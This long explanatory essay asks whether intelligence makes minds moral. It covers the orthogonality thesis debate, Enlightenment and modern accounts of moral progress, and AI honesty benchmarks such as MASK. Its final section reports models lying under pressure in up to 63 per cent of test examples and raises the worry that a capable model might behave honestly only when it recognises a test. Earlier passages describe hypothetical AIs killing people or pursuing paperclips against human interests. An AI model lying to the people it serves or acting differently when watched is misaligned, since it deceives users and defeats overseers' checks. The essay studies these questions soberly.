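The third step is the doubtful one. The borrower can admit that other people have just as good a reason to lie and still hope that they don't. Similarly, a driver who knows an empty back road isn't irrational to be glad that others don't use it, though they have as much reason to as she does. A Kantian would answer that the driver deceives nobody, whereas the borrower takes advantage of a rule that he expects others to keep. That explains well why the borrower is unfair, but it's harder to show that he has also made a mistake in reasoning.

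In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) attribute to Kant the view that more rational or intelligent beings have better moral insight and are more strongly moved by it. Given what Kant says about the villain, this describes his view of rationality much better than his view of intelligence.

Gewirth's argument, from *Reason and Morality* (1978), starts from what every agent needs. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, summarises its conclusion: all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. In outline, an agent has to reason like this:

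1. I act to get things that I consider worth having.
2. I couldn't act at all without some freedom and well-being, so I must consider them necessary.
3. So I must claim a right to them, and think that other people ought not to take them away.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

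Here too the third step is the weakest. A chess player may badly need her queen without thinking that her opponent has a duty not to capture it. A ruthless man could say that he wants his freedom, will fight anyone who threatens it and expects others to do the same. He would contradict himself only if he also said that others were obliged to leave him alone, and he doesn't need to say that.

### Reason without desire

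These arguments might be bound to fail if, as David Hume held, beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A traveller who learns that her train leaves in five minutes will run only if she wants to catch it. Likewise, someone who learns that his plan would hurt people will drop it only if he doesn't want them hurt. On this view, reasoning can correct our beliefs and find better means to our ends, but the ends have to come from something else.

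The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern version of this idea its name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but a machine need not care about any of them.

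The orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate people. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can, a strong enough desire could override them. A mind might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. He could book a painful operation for a Tuesday and find the best surgeon in the country. If perfect rationality requires sensible ends, he isn't perfectly rational, and perhaps no wicked person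 is either. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, because it is about intelligence.

### Could such a mind exist?

Armstrong points out that the thesis is false if taken literally. A mind that most wanted to be stupid would not stay clever for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with almost any other goal.

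He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward its designer specifies. AIXI would need impossible amounts of computing power. But we can imagine an agent like it, with some goal $G$, designing a smaller agent that could run on real machines and would pursue $G$ as well as possible. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent real-world agent could have goal $G$ must say that even this ideal agent would fail to design one.

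For machines about as intelligent as people, Armstrong points to the range of goals people already have. There are saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants", and a digital copy of any of their brains would presumably share the original person's aims. People also work hard at things they care nothing about, because an employer pays them or someone holds a gun to their heads. If a programmer combined the worker and the employer in one system, it could pursue anything the employer part can measure.

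For machines far more intelligent than people, he imagines an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. He then imagines connecting it to an ordinary machine with goal $G$. The ordinary machine queries the oracle to find which action would best achieve $G$, takes that action, and repeats the process. Together they make a superhuman agent with goal $G$, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that oracles are possible.

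One objection is that if all superior minds are good, the oracle will be good too and may refuse to help, just as a decent chemist refuses to answer a poisoner's questions. This is plausible if the oracle has aims of its own, but much less so if it only makes predictions. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He admits he hasn't proved the thesis for machines people could actually build, but he thinks his arguments make it more likely.

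### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, which tells you very little about what you will find. A pack of cards can be in almost any order, but a new pack is nearly always in the same one, because the factory sorts it. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't make it practically easy to give a superintelligent machine any goal we like. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the thesis as meaning that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

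According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind can be highly intelligent and still have wicked goals. People go beyond the thesis when they use it to argue that a superintelligent machine would probably be wicked. Its critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat arguments that wicked superintelligence is unlikely as proof that it is impossible. To judge how likely it is, we need to know how intelligent minds come about.

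Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that removing one ability would badly damage the other. If so, minds that became highly intelligent would normally become morally sensitive on the way. Dung replies that developers can choose almost any reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to get more of a numerical reward. Some programs have become extremely good at collecting points in video games by going round in circles. But Dung admits that skill at one game is a long way from skill at everything. It remains an open question whether developers could produce very broad abilities with just any reward.

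*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects stories about paperclip-maximizing AIs as highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what a living thing learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about evolved creatures, but their values needn't be good ones. A fox, for example, learns to kill hens because it needs to eat.

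Lists of famous people don't help much either. Armstrong lists scientists who did or supported terrible things, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, while Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few of the great scientists of the time supported the Nazis. Both lists are hand-picked, and many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish, like Einstein, so they had reasons to oppose Hitler that had nothing to do with their intelligence.

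### Would it change its mind?

People sometimes question their deepest aims. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could stop one day and ask whether it was worth doing. Müller and Cannon argue that a mind superior to ours in almost every way should also be better at questioning its aims.

They use the point against a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. In their view, a machine could escape our control only if it had general intelligence, the kind that lets people step back from a task and see what else matters. But they think that only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, can be combined with any goal. If "intelligence" has different meanings in different premises, the conclusion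 doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone. They don't expect it to realise that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why the program's thinking should stop there.

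Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program wouldn't have to stop, because it could understand every one of those thoughts and not care. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and its only one is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Dung compares the machine to a football player who wants his team to win. The player has a reason not to let that wish change, because he might then join the other side.

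There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip maker switches goals because doing so will lead to more paperclips. In a more ordinary case described by Bostrom, an agent that others can't trust will miss good deals, so even a selfish one may decide to start valuing kept promises for their own sake and let others check that it does.

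But people do change their deepest aims without a bribe or a threat. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't do the same, Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never really been paperclips. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives like breathing and eating, which we don't revise. That is hard to believe, because hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of other aims. His other suggestion, that machines may differ from people in this respect, is more plausible.

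Müller and Cannon are right that a very intelligent mind could question its aims, but we can't infer from this which aims it would have afterwards. A woman brought up to be kind can also question kindness and decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

### If there are moral truths

Reflection would lead reliably towards goodness if there were a right answer to find, and if finding it made a difference to what the thinker did. That gives the strongest argument against the orthogonality thesis:

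1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. This view is called moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This view is called motivational internalism.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent mind, that motivation would be stronger than any other.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what is right.

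Häggström calls the combination that this argument needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Each premise has its opponents.

| Premise | Who denies or doubts it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | Häggström | He is highly sceptical of realism, and thinks people can argue usefully about ethics without it |
| An intelligent mind would discover them | Bostrom | It could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires |
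| Moral judgements motivate | Hume | A belief moves nobody without a desire |
| The moral motive would win | Bostrom | A strong enough desire for something else could override it |

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both ($0.65 \times 0.41$). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Philosophers could be wrong in either direction.

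*Against Coercion* (2026) defends a version of this argument. It suggests that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, people and AI systems have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. It also points out that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. Knowing the moral law may therefore not be enough to make a being good, because it might still break that law.

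Even if the whole argument works, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in a later book. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way for us and converting the rest of the universe. *Against Coercion* also accepts that a machine that followed objective moral truths would do so whether or not its designers wanted it to.

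### The amoralist

The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who understands morality but doesn't care about it. We can imagine an ethics professor who writes excellent papers and gives her students wise advice but feels no inclination to follow any of it. She believes she ought to repay her brother, but she keeps the money. If such a person is possible, moral judgements don't always motivate the people who make them. Psychopathic offenders may be partial real-life examples, since they seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong.

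Some internalists respond by weakening their claim, saying that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. As Dung points out, a superintelligent machine might be neither, so the weaker claim wouldn't guarantee that it behaved well.

Strong internalists keep the original claim and say that the professor isn't making a sincere moral judgement. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to mean what other people call obligatory, or doesn't fully grasp the concept. Dung is willing to accept this, but argues that it doesn't help. Strong internalists agree that someone could write the papers and keep the money, and deny only that she judges that she ought to repay it. A machine could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Strong internalism would imply that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

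The realist's argument therefore uses two ideas of discovering a moral truth. If discovery means being able to give and defend the right answers, a very intelligent mind might well manage it, but the professor shows that it needn't be moved by them. If discovery means making a genuine moral judgement, then on the strong internalist view the mind would be moved, but we no longer have a reason to think that intelligence is enough to make such a judgement. In both cases, good conduct requires more than intelligence.

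A realist can still reply that the professor's indifference is a kind of ignorance, because perhaps nobody fully understands how bad agony is without wanting it to stop. That may be true, but she could lack this understanding and still be brilliant at physics, strategy and fundraising. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, the realist would have to show that lacking it made her worse at such things, which brings us back to Railton's suggestion.

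### Knowledge for people who already care

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues that it would be very odd for a mind to excel at every kind of reasoning except moral reasoning. The blogger points out that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which it can't see or touch, it may be able to discover moral truths too. We can imagine a genius who is right about everything except evolution, but we wouldn't expect to meet one. On this view, we also shouldn't expect to meet a genius who thinks paperclips matter more than happiness. The blogger puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85 per cent and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds.

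The comparison with calculus has a weakness. If a machine gets its calculus wrong, its rockets miss, so rewarding it for successful rockets will also tend to correct the mistake. To predict people, a machine also has to know what they consider wrong, but it can do this without sharing their view or caring about it, and its plans won't suffer in any obvious way.

The essay opens with Aaronson's challenge that someone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education and enlightenment as ways of making people morally better. Readers of the essay had a good answer. A child who doesn't realise that stealing upsets people may stop once somebody explains it, because she already minds whether people are upset. A psychopath could learn the same fact and carry on stealing. Knowledge can improve the conduct of people who already care about others, and most people do,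 at least a little. So a believer in the orthogonality thesis can think that schools and science have made people behave better, but she can't assume that the same lessons would improve a mind that started with no concern for anybody.

Another reader asked why ordinary people disagree so much about morality if they are clever enough to see moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog had already pointed out, when discussing clever psychopaths, that clever people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, and that a superintelligent machine would presumably settle that question. A realist could say the same about moral disagreements, but settling them would only show that the machine knew the answers. The blogger also concedes that an unconscious machine might never find out that pleasure is worth having, though a clever enough one might work it out or try to become conscious.

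### Putting good ends into the definition

One way to end the dispute is to define intelligence to include choosing one's goals wisely. Rafizadeh may have meant something like this when he said he wasn't using the word in its traditional sense. Müller and Cannon suspect that notions of intelligence range from a purely instrumental one to one that allows unlimited reflection on goals. We are free to choose a broad one.

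If we define intelligence to include having good ends, a perfectly intelligent mind could not be wicked, just as a bachelor can't be married. The finance director would still forge accounts as well as before, but we could no longer call her highly intelligent. An IQ test or a capability index measures how well a person or machine solves a given set of problems, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. Under the new definition, these tests would measure only part of intelligence, and a machine with a record score might not be very intelligent.

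It would therefore be a mistake to treat a score on a test of cleverness as evidence of intelligence in the broad sense. Suppose two people apply to manage a pension fund. They get identical marks on every test of reasoning, but one would steal from the fund if he had the chance. On the broad definition, the honest applicant is more intelligent. To find out which one is honest, the trustees would have to ask the applicants' former employers about missing money, as they would under the narrow definition.

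## Has humanity become better as it has become more knowledgeable?

If knowledge improves the conduct of people who already care about others, societies might become kinder or fairer over the generations as they learn more. Scholars were already arguing in the eighteenth century about whether this had happened.

### Rousseau's prize essay

In 1750 the Academy of Dijon, a French learned society, offered a prize for the best essay on whether the revival of the sciences and the arts had purified morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, then an obscure writer from Geneva, won by answering that the revival had corrupted them. In his *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, he says that virtue has always fallen as learning rose, as regularly as the tides follow the moon.

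Rousseau's evidence is mostly a list of learned societies that were conquered. Egypt became the birthplace of philosophy, and then one foreign army after another conquered it. Greece lost its freedom to Macedon as its arts advanced. China gave its highest offices to scholars but could not keep out the Tartars. He contrasts these peoples with the Spartans, the early Persians and the Germans, who in his account were unlearned, brave and good.

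Much of Rousseau's evidence of moral decline concerns lost wars, and losing a war doesn't make a people wicked. He counts military courage as a virtue, and he imagines a Roman hero saying that the only talent worthy of Rome was conquering the world and making virtue reign there. Sparta, his favourite example, could spend its time training for war because the helots, a people it held in bondage, grew its food.

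Rousseau is more convincing about how learning might do harm. Polite manners make everyone look alike, he says, so people find out who their friends are only in a crisis, when it is too late. He claims that people could once see through each other more easily, not that human nature used to be better. He also complains that people now ask whether a man is talented and no longer whether he is honest: "There are a thousand prizes for fine discourses, none for fine actions." This is a good objection to using intelligence as the main measure of progress, and it doesn't depend on his account of history. If people can win honours only for talent, they have less reason to work at being honest, even if talent itself does them no harm.

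### Condorcet's chain

Condorcet, in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), took the opposite view. Condorcet wrote the book while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, and he died in a prison cell the year before it appeared. In the translation published by the Online Library of Liberty, he says that nature has connected truth, happiness and virtue "by a chain which cannot be broken". His argument runs roughly as follows:

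1. Errors in morals and politics rest on philosophical mistakes, which are themselves connected with mistakes about nature.
2. Science corrects these mistakes, and its methods teach people to distrust opinions that rest only on habit or authority.
3. People who understand morality and their own interests better also behave better, because harmful acts usually come from a mistaken view of one's interests or from passions one hasn't learned to control.
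4. Better laws bring each person's interests closer to everyone else's, which makes it easier to do right.

Like Socrates, Condorcet treats wrongdoing largely as miscalculation. But a merchant who gets rich by selling slaves may have calculated his interests correctly. A law could make the trade unprofitable, but legislators would have to pass it, and the merchant may have friends among them who would oppose it. If it did pass, he might obey it only out of self-interest.

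Some of Condorcet's forecasts have held up well. A century and a half before French women could vote, he argued that nothing in women's bodies, intellects or feelings could justify denying them equal rights. He also expected people to come to see war as the most terrible of crimes. Many people now do, but only after two world wars between some of the best-educated nations.

### The rise in IQ scores

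Condorcet thought that the human intellect might stay the same while people's methods of discovery improved. But people's scores on IQ tests kept rising during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. It is easy to miss because test makers regularly reset the scale to keep the average at 100.

The science writer Michael Shermer argues in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* that the rise in IQ scores has a moral counterpart. He says a person of average intelligence today would have scored about 130 a century ago. By the same arithmetic, an average person from that time would score about 70 today, low enough for a psychologist to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But most of our great-grandparents managed farms, shops and households well, so they can't have been that much less able in general.

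Shermer's own details better support the interpretation that people have become more skilled at thinking in abstract categories, or at least more used to it. Scores for information, arithmetic and vocabulary have risen only slightly. Nearly all the improvement came in two parts of the test, "similarities", where people say what two things have in common, and "matrices", where they complete abstract patterns. According to Big Think, one theory is that people now live among more symbols. Flynn thought that the spread of scientific reasoning had also played a part.

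### A moral Flynn effect?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history, which he attributes partly to a "moral Flynn effect". As Big Think summarises it, better abstract reasoning lets people step back from their own narrow point of view and think in more universal terms, which leads them to better moral commitments, including avoiding violence. Another Big Think essay reports that he accuses past eras of "moral stupidity" for regarding other groups as subhuman.

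Pinker says only that the idea of a moral Flynn effect "is not crazy", but Shermer believes it. Shermer suggests that as people became better at seeing that dogs and rabbits are both mammals, they also became better at seeing people of different races as members of a single group.

The IQ scores support the claim that abstract reasoning has improved, but not the claim that this made people more moral. People can also use categories to exclude others, as German officials did when they worked out which people of partly Jewish descent to sterilise. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, long before anyone took an IQ test, and both world wars happened while scores were rising. A moral Flynn effect could therefore at most help explain later changes, such as the better treatment of racial minorities.

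### Singer's escalator

Pinker credits the philosopher Peter Singer with the image of reason as an escalator. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compares beginning to reason with "stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight". The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know they were on the way to square roots and calculus, but those later discoveries followed logically from the use of numbers.

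Singer thinks ethics may have developed in a similar way. Suppose a woman takes nuts another member of her tribe has gathered, but says that nobody may take hers. The others will ask why the two cases are different. She can't just say she likes having more nuts, because that gives them no reason to agree. She needs a reason the whole group could accept. A warrior might say that good fighters deserve a bigger share, but then he has to accept a smaller one when he gets too old to fight.

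Singer argues that once people are used to giving impartial reasons, they can question their own customs too, especially when they discover that other peoples have different ones. He retells a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. Darius then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what it would take to make them burn the bodies, and they were just as horrified. Singer concludes that the only basis for ethics that survives this kind of questioning is giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

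He admits that this account is one-sided and partly speculative, because "ideas leave no fossils". It also concerns which rules a group could justify, and he leaves for later whether it is rational for each member to follow them.

The argument also works better within a group than between groups. The woman has to justify herself because she lives with the people she took from. If the whole tribe raids the next valley, its members have to justify the raid only to each other, not to the victims. Singer believes that reasoning tends to spread beyond such limits "unless crushed by countervailing forces". That is a large exception, and we need historical evidence to judge how often it applies.

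### Bright children and liberal adults

If Pinker is right, people who reason better should also have broader moral sympathies. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, followed a representative sample of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those with higher general intelligence at ten tended at thirty to be less traditional, more socially liberal, more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women and more trusting of the democratic system. Educational qualifications explained part of this association, but the social class of people's jobs explained none of it.

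The adult attitudes can't have caused the childhood scores, but the children's parents may have influenced both. The study also compares people of the same generation, so it can't show that a rise in scores from one generation to the next has the same effect. Perhaps clever people are just quicker to pick up whatever opinions educated people around them respect. In Britain in 2000 those opinions were mostly liberal, but early in the twentieth century many educated British people supported eugenics, which aimed to improve the population by controlling who had children.

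Liberal attitudes are not the same as goodness. A landlord can give antiracist answers on a questionnaire and still turn away black tenants, and a man who thinks mothers should stay at home may spend his evenings looking after a sick neighbour. Except for one American survey, the personality studies found almost no link between intelligence and compassion, so more intelligent people may differ from others more in their opinions than in their kindness.

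The same objection applies to whole societies. In *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of Pinker's book, Hendrickson (2013) points out that Pinker welcomes the "erosion of family, tribe, tradition, and religion" by individualism, reason and science. Many religious people would call this erosion a loss. The objection is much weaker for racism or slavery, because people who disagree about religion can still agree that it is wrong to own someone.

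### Educated slave owners

Societies known for their learning have also practiced slavery and genocide. Athens kept slaves in the time of Plato and Aristotle. Thomas Jefferson, who founded a university and wrote that all men are created equal, enslaved hundreds of people. Germany had some of the best universities in the world when it turned to genocide. These cases contradict Condorcet's claim that truth, happiness and virtue are inseparable, but they leave open the weaker claim that knowledge usually makes people better.

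Some critics blame the Enlightenment for racism, slavery, imperialism and genocide. Pinker replies in *Enlightenment Wars* that these crimes are as old as civilisation, and that people first identified them as evils and tried to end them during the Enlightenment. A textbook quoted on Carleton College's page about Rousseau's *Discourse on the Arts and Sciences* reports that people have seen the Enlightenment both as a liberating movement and as one that justified racism and European empire.

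Pinker is right that learning didn't create slavery, but it helped slavery grow. Better ships, insurance and bookkeeping let an English merchant profit from enslaving people he would never meet. At the same time, learning gave people better arguments against slavery.

### Safety before sympathy

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain moral progress differently in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people can develop a narrow or an inclusive morality, depending on their circumstances. When disease, hunger or hostile outsiders threaten them, people tend to become suspicious of strangers. When they are safe and their institutions work well, treating strangers as equals is less risky, and people are more open to arguments for doing so.

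On this account, knowledge makes people better in large part indirectly, by giving them medicine, food and stable government. The account also implies that progress can reverse. If a highly educated population starts to feel threatened, it should become less generous to outsiders even though its members can reason as well as before, which the escalator alone gives us no reason to expect.

Buchanan distinguishes moral progress from changes that merely make things better from a moral point of view. If thieves stop stealing bread because bread has become cheap, bakers are better off, but the thieves may be no more honest than before.

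### How Britain abolished slavery

The abolition of slavery in Britain's empire is a good test of these explanations, because Britain had an educated public, a strong case against slavery and a great deal of money invested in it. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

Argument certainly changed some people's minds. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a young man at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He mainly wanted to win, and he did, but he couldn't stop thinking about what he had read. On his way to London he decided that if his essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade, and he spent much of his life trying to do so. His experience fits Singer's comparison of reasoning to an escalator, which can take people to conclusions they didn't foresee when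 they started.

More than two thousand years before Clarkson, Aristotle reported that some people considered slavery unjust. Slavery continued anyway, so a good argument was not enough to end it.

The new element was organisation. In 1787 Clarkson and a mostly Quaker group set up a committee in London. Clarkson collected evidence from sailors in the slave ports, and the campaigners circulated a diagram of captives packed into a ship called the *Brookes*. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and many gave up sugar from the slave plantations. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and travelled around Britain promoting it. British readers could now hear from a victim of their own country's slave trade, whereas Singer's tribe could raid the next valley without hearing from the people it harmed.

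The campaign against the slave trade spread knowledge, and it worked best on people who disliked cruelty and had no money at stake. The planters and slave traders already knew the facts, often at first hand, and many of them were well educated and used their education to defend the trade.

After Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, many politicians came to regard popular campaigns as dangerous. This fear stalled abolition for more than a decade, although the arguments for it were as good as ever. Buchanan and Powell's account would lead us to expect this. But Parliament also banned the slave trade during the war. Campaigners had made this easier in 1806 with a law against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented as a measure to help win the war.

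Historians disagree about how far economic interest explains abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its West Indian colonies became less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. If Drescher is right, economic interest alone can't explain why Britain gave up a profitable business.

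Self-interest is easier to see in Britain's 1833 law abolishing slavery. Enslaved people in Jamaica had recently risen in a huge revolt, which showed that keeping them enslaved would be costly and dangerous. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838.

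Abolition therefore supports part of each account. Without the moral argument, Clarkson would have had no reason to organise, and it's hard to see why so many people with nothing to gain would have signed petitions. But turning that argument into law took decades of organising, and people who knew just as much about slavery fought to keep it.

### Why people think morals are getting worse

Many people would agree with Rousseau that morality has declined, at least in their own times. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about moral change that pollsters asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

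In another study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from one to seven. The average rating was 5.1 both for the year participants were born and for twenty years earlier. It fell to 5.0 for the year they turned twenty and 4.3 for 2021. Whatever their age, people seemed to think the decline had begun around the time they were born.

Mastroianni and Gilbert then examined what people had said about behaviour in their own day. They used 107 questions that 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020, such as whether they had recently been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If morals had been getting worse, people should have reported worse behaviour over time, but the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in their answers.

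They suggest that the illusion arises because people hear more about bad behaviour than good, but forget the bad more quickly. Suppose someone hears about six bad deeds and four good ones every year. Twenty years later, she has forgotten half the bad deeds and a quarter of the good ones from that first year, so she remembers three of each. The past seems evenly balanced and the present mostly bad, although nothing has changed.

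The widespread belief in moral decline is poor evidence of actual decline, because people hold it whether or not morals are declining. But Mastroianni and Gilbert's study doesn't show that humanity has made moral progress. Its surveys cover only a few decades and mostly concern everyday decency. For the longer history of slaughter, slavery and murder, it relies on other research, which suggests that all three have become much less common over the past few centuries.

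The steady answers also weigh against Shermer's view, because if better abstract reasoning had made people kinder in daily life, reports of everyday behaviour should have improved as IQ scores rose. People did improve on one measure, cooperation in laboratory games with the same structure as the choice facing two farmers at harvest. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite research by Yuan and colleagues, who found that this cooperation increased between 1956 and 2017.

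Even people who believe in moral decline make exceptions. In the American surveys, 59 per cent said the treatment of African Americans had improved, 51 per cent said the same about people with physical disabilities, and 50 per cent about gay people. These are only perceptions, but they fit a narrower version of Pinker's claim, in which people have come to treat more groups decently without becoming more courteous to strangers in everyday life.

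## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

Moral change in a society takes decades and has many causes, so historians can rarely say how much of it came from knowledge. AI models are quicker to compare, because companies release more capable ones every few months and researchers can put the same questions to dozens of them. If intelligence tends to improve conduct, more capable models should lie less, refuse harmful tasks more often and give in less often to pressure to behave badly.

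Tests of this kind measure only what models do. A model might behave well without caring about anyone, just as a person might leave a wallet alone out of prudence.

### How to catch a model lying

A model can give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it does know and has a reason to hide it. Many tests of truthfulness treat these as the same failure, so a model can raise its score just by learning more facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured them separately. Their test has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5 per cent in 2020. It works like this:

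1. The researchers give the model a task that creates a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement that the true figure would spoil.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count them as the model's belief.
3. A second AI model reads the answers and records what each one claims about the fact.
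4. If the claim under pressure contradicts the belief, the researchers count it as a lie. They compare the belief with the truth to get a separate score for accuracy.

A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one. A model that always puts the poverty rate at 3 per cent, and writes that figure in the press statement, is honest but wrong. If a model gives the true figure of 11.4 per cent when asked neutrally but writes 3 per cent in the statement, it is lying, even though its belief is accurate.

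Of ten leading models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent. No model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples, because models also gave evasive answers to many questions or had no consistent belief.

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to its capability. Models with more compute generally scored higher on accuracy and lower on honesty. Compute's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures, was 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

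This doesn't mean that knowledge made them dishonest, because much of the pressure in the test comes from instructions, and a large model may be better at following an instruction to write something false. Ren and colleagues think the differences in honesty come largely from developers' design decisions and from fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds.

### Do newer models lie less?

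An informal analysis of later MASK scores found the opposite pattern. It compared how often models avoided lying with how well they did on three capability tests.

| Capability test | Correlation with not lying | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0.15 | 28 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 0.52 | 26 |
| LiveBench (a regularly updated mix of tasks) | 0.47 | 24 |

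The first correlation could easily be due to chance. All three correlations rose when the analyst left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for such a capable model.

The analyst hoped that the methods developers use to make models behave well might work better on smarter models, but listed several reasons for doubt. Developers may have tuned their models to do well on popular tests. A capable model might recognise a test and behave honestly only during it. Some other factor, such as more training on human feedback, could have raised both sets of scores. The test was also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models, since one version of Claude 4 Sonnet avoided lying 95 per cent of the time.

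The scoring is also a problem because it counts every answer that isn't a lie as a success. A model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues used the same scoring to calculate their correlation of −0.60, so evasive models could have distorted both results.

### When knowledge passes for goodness

Ren and colleagues, some of whom had written about the problem in 2024, warn against "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more of the myths, and then rose as models grew further. A company could advertise that rise as growing honesty when its models had mostly learned which myths were false.

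Safety tests for AI agents (models that carry out jobs using software tools) can have the same weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four of these tests in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which ones show unsafe behaviour. Across 20 models, one measure of success on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Recognising danger is useful, but a model that can do it can still act unsafely.

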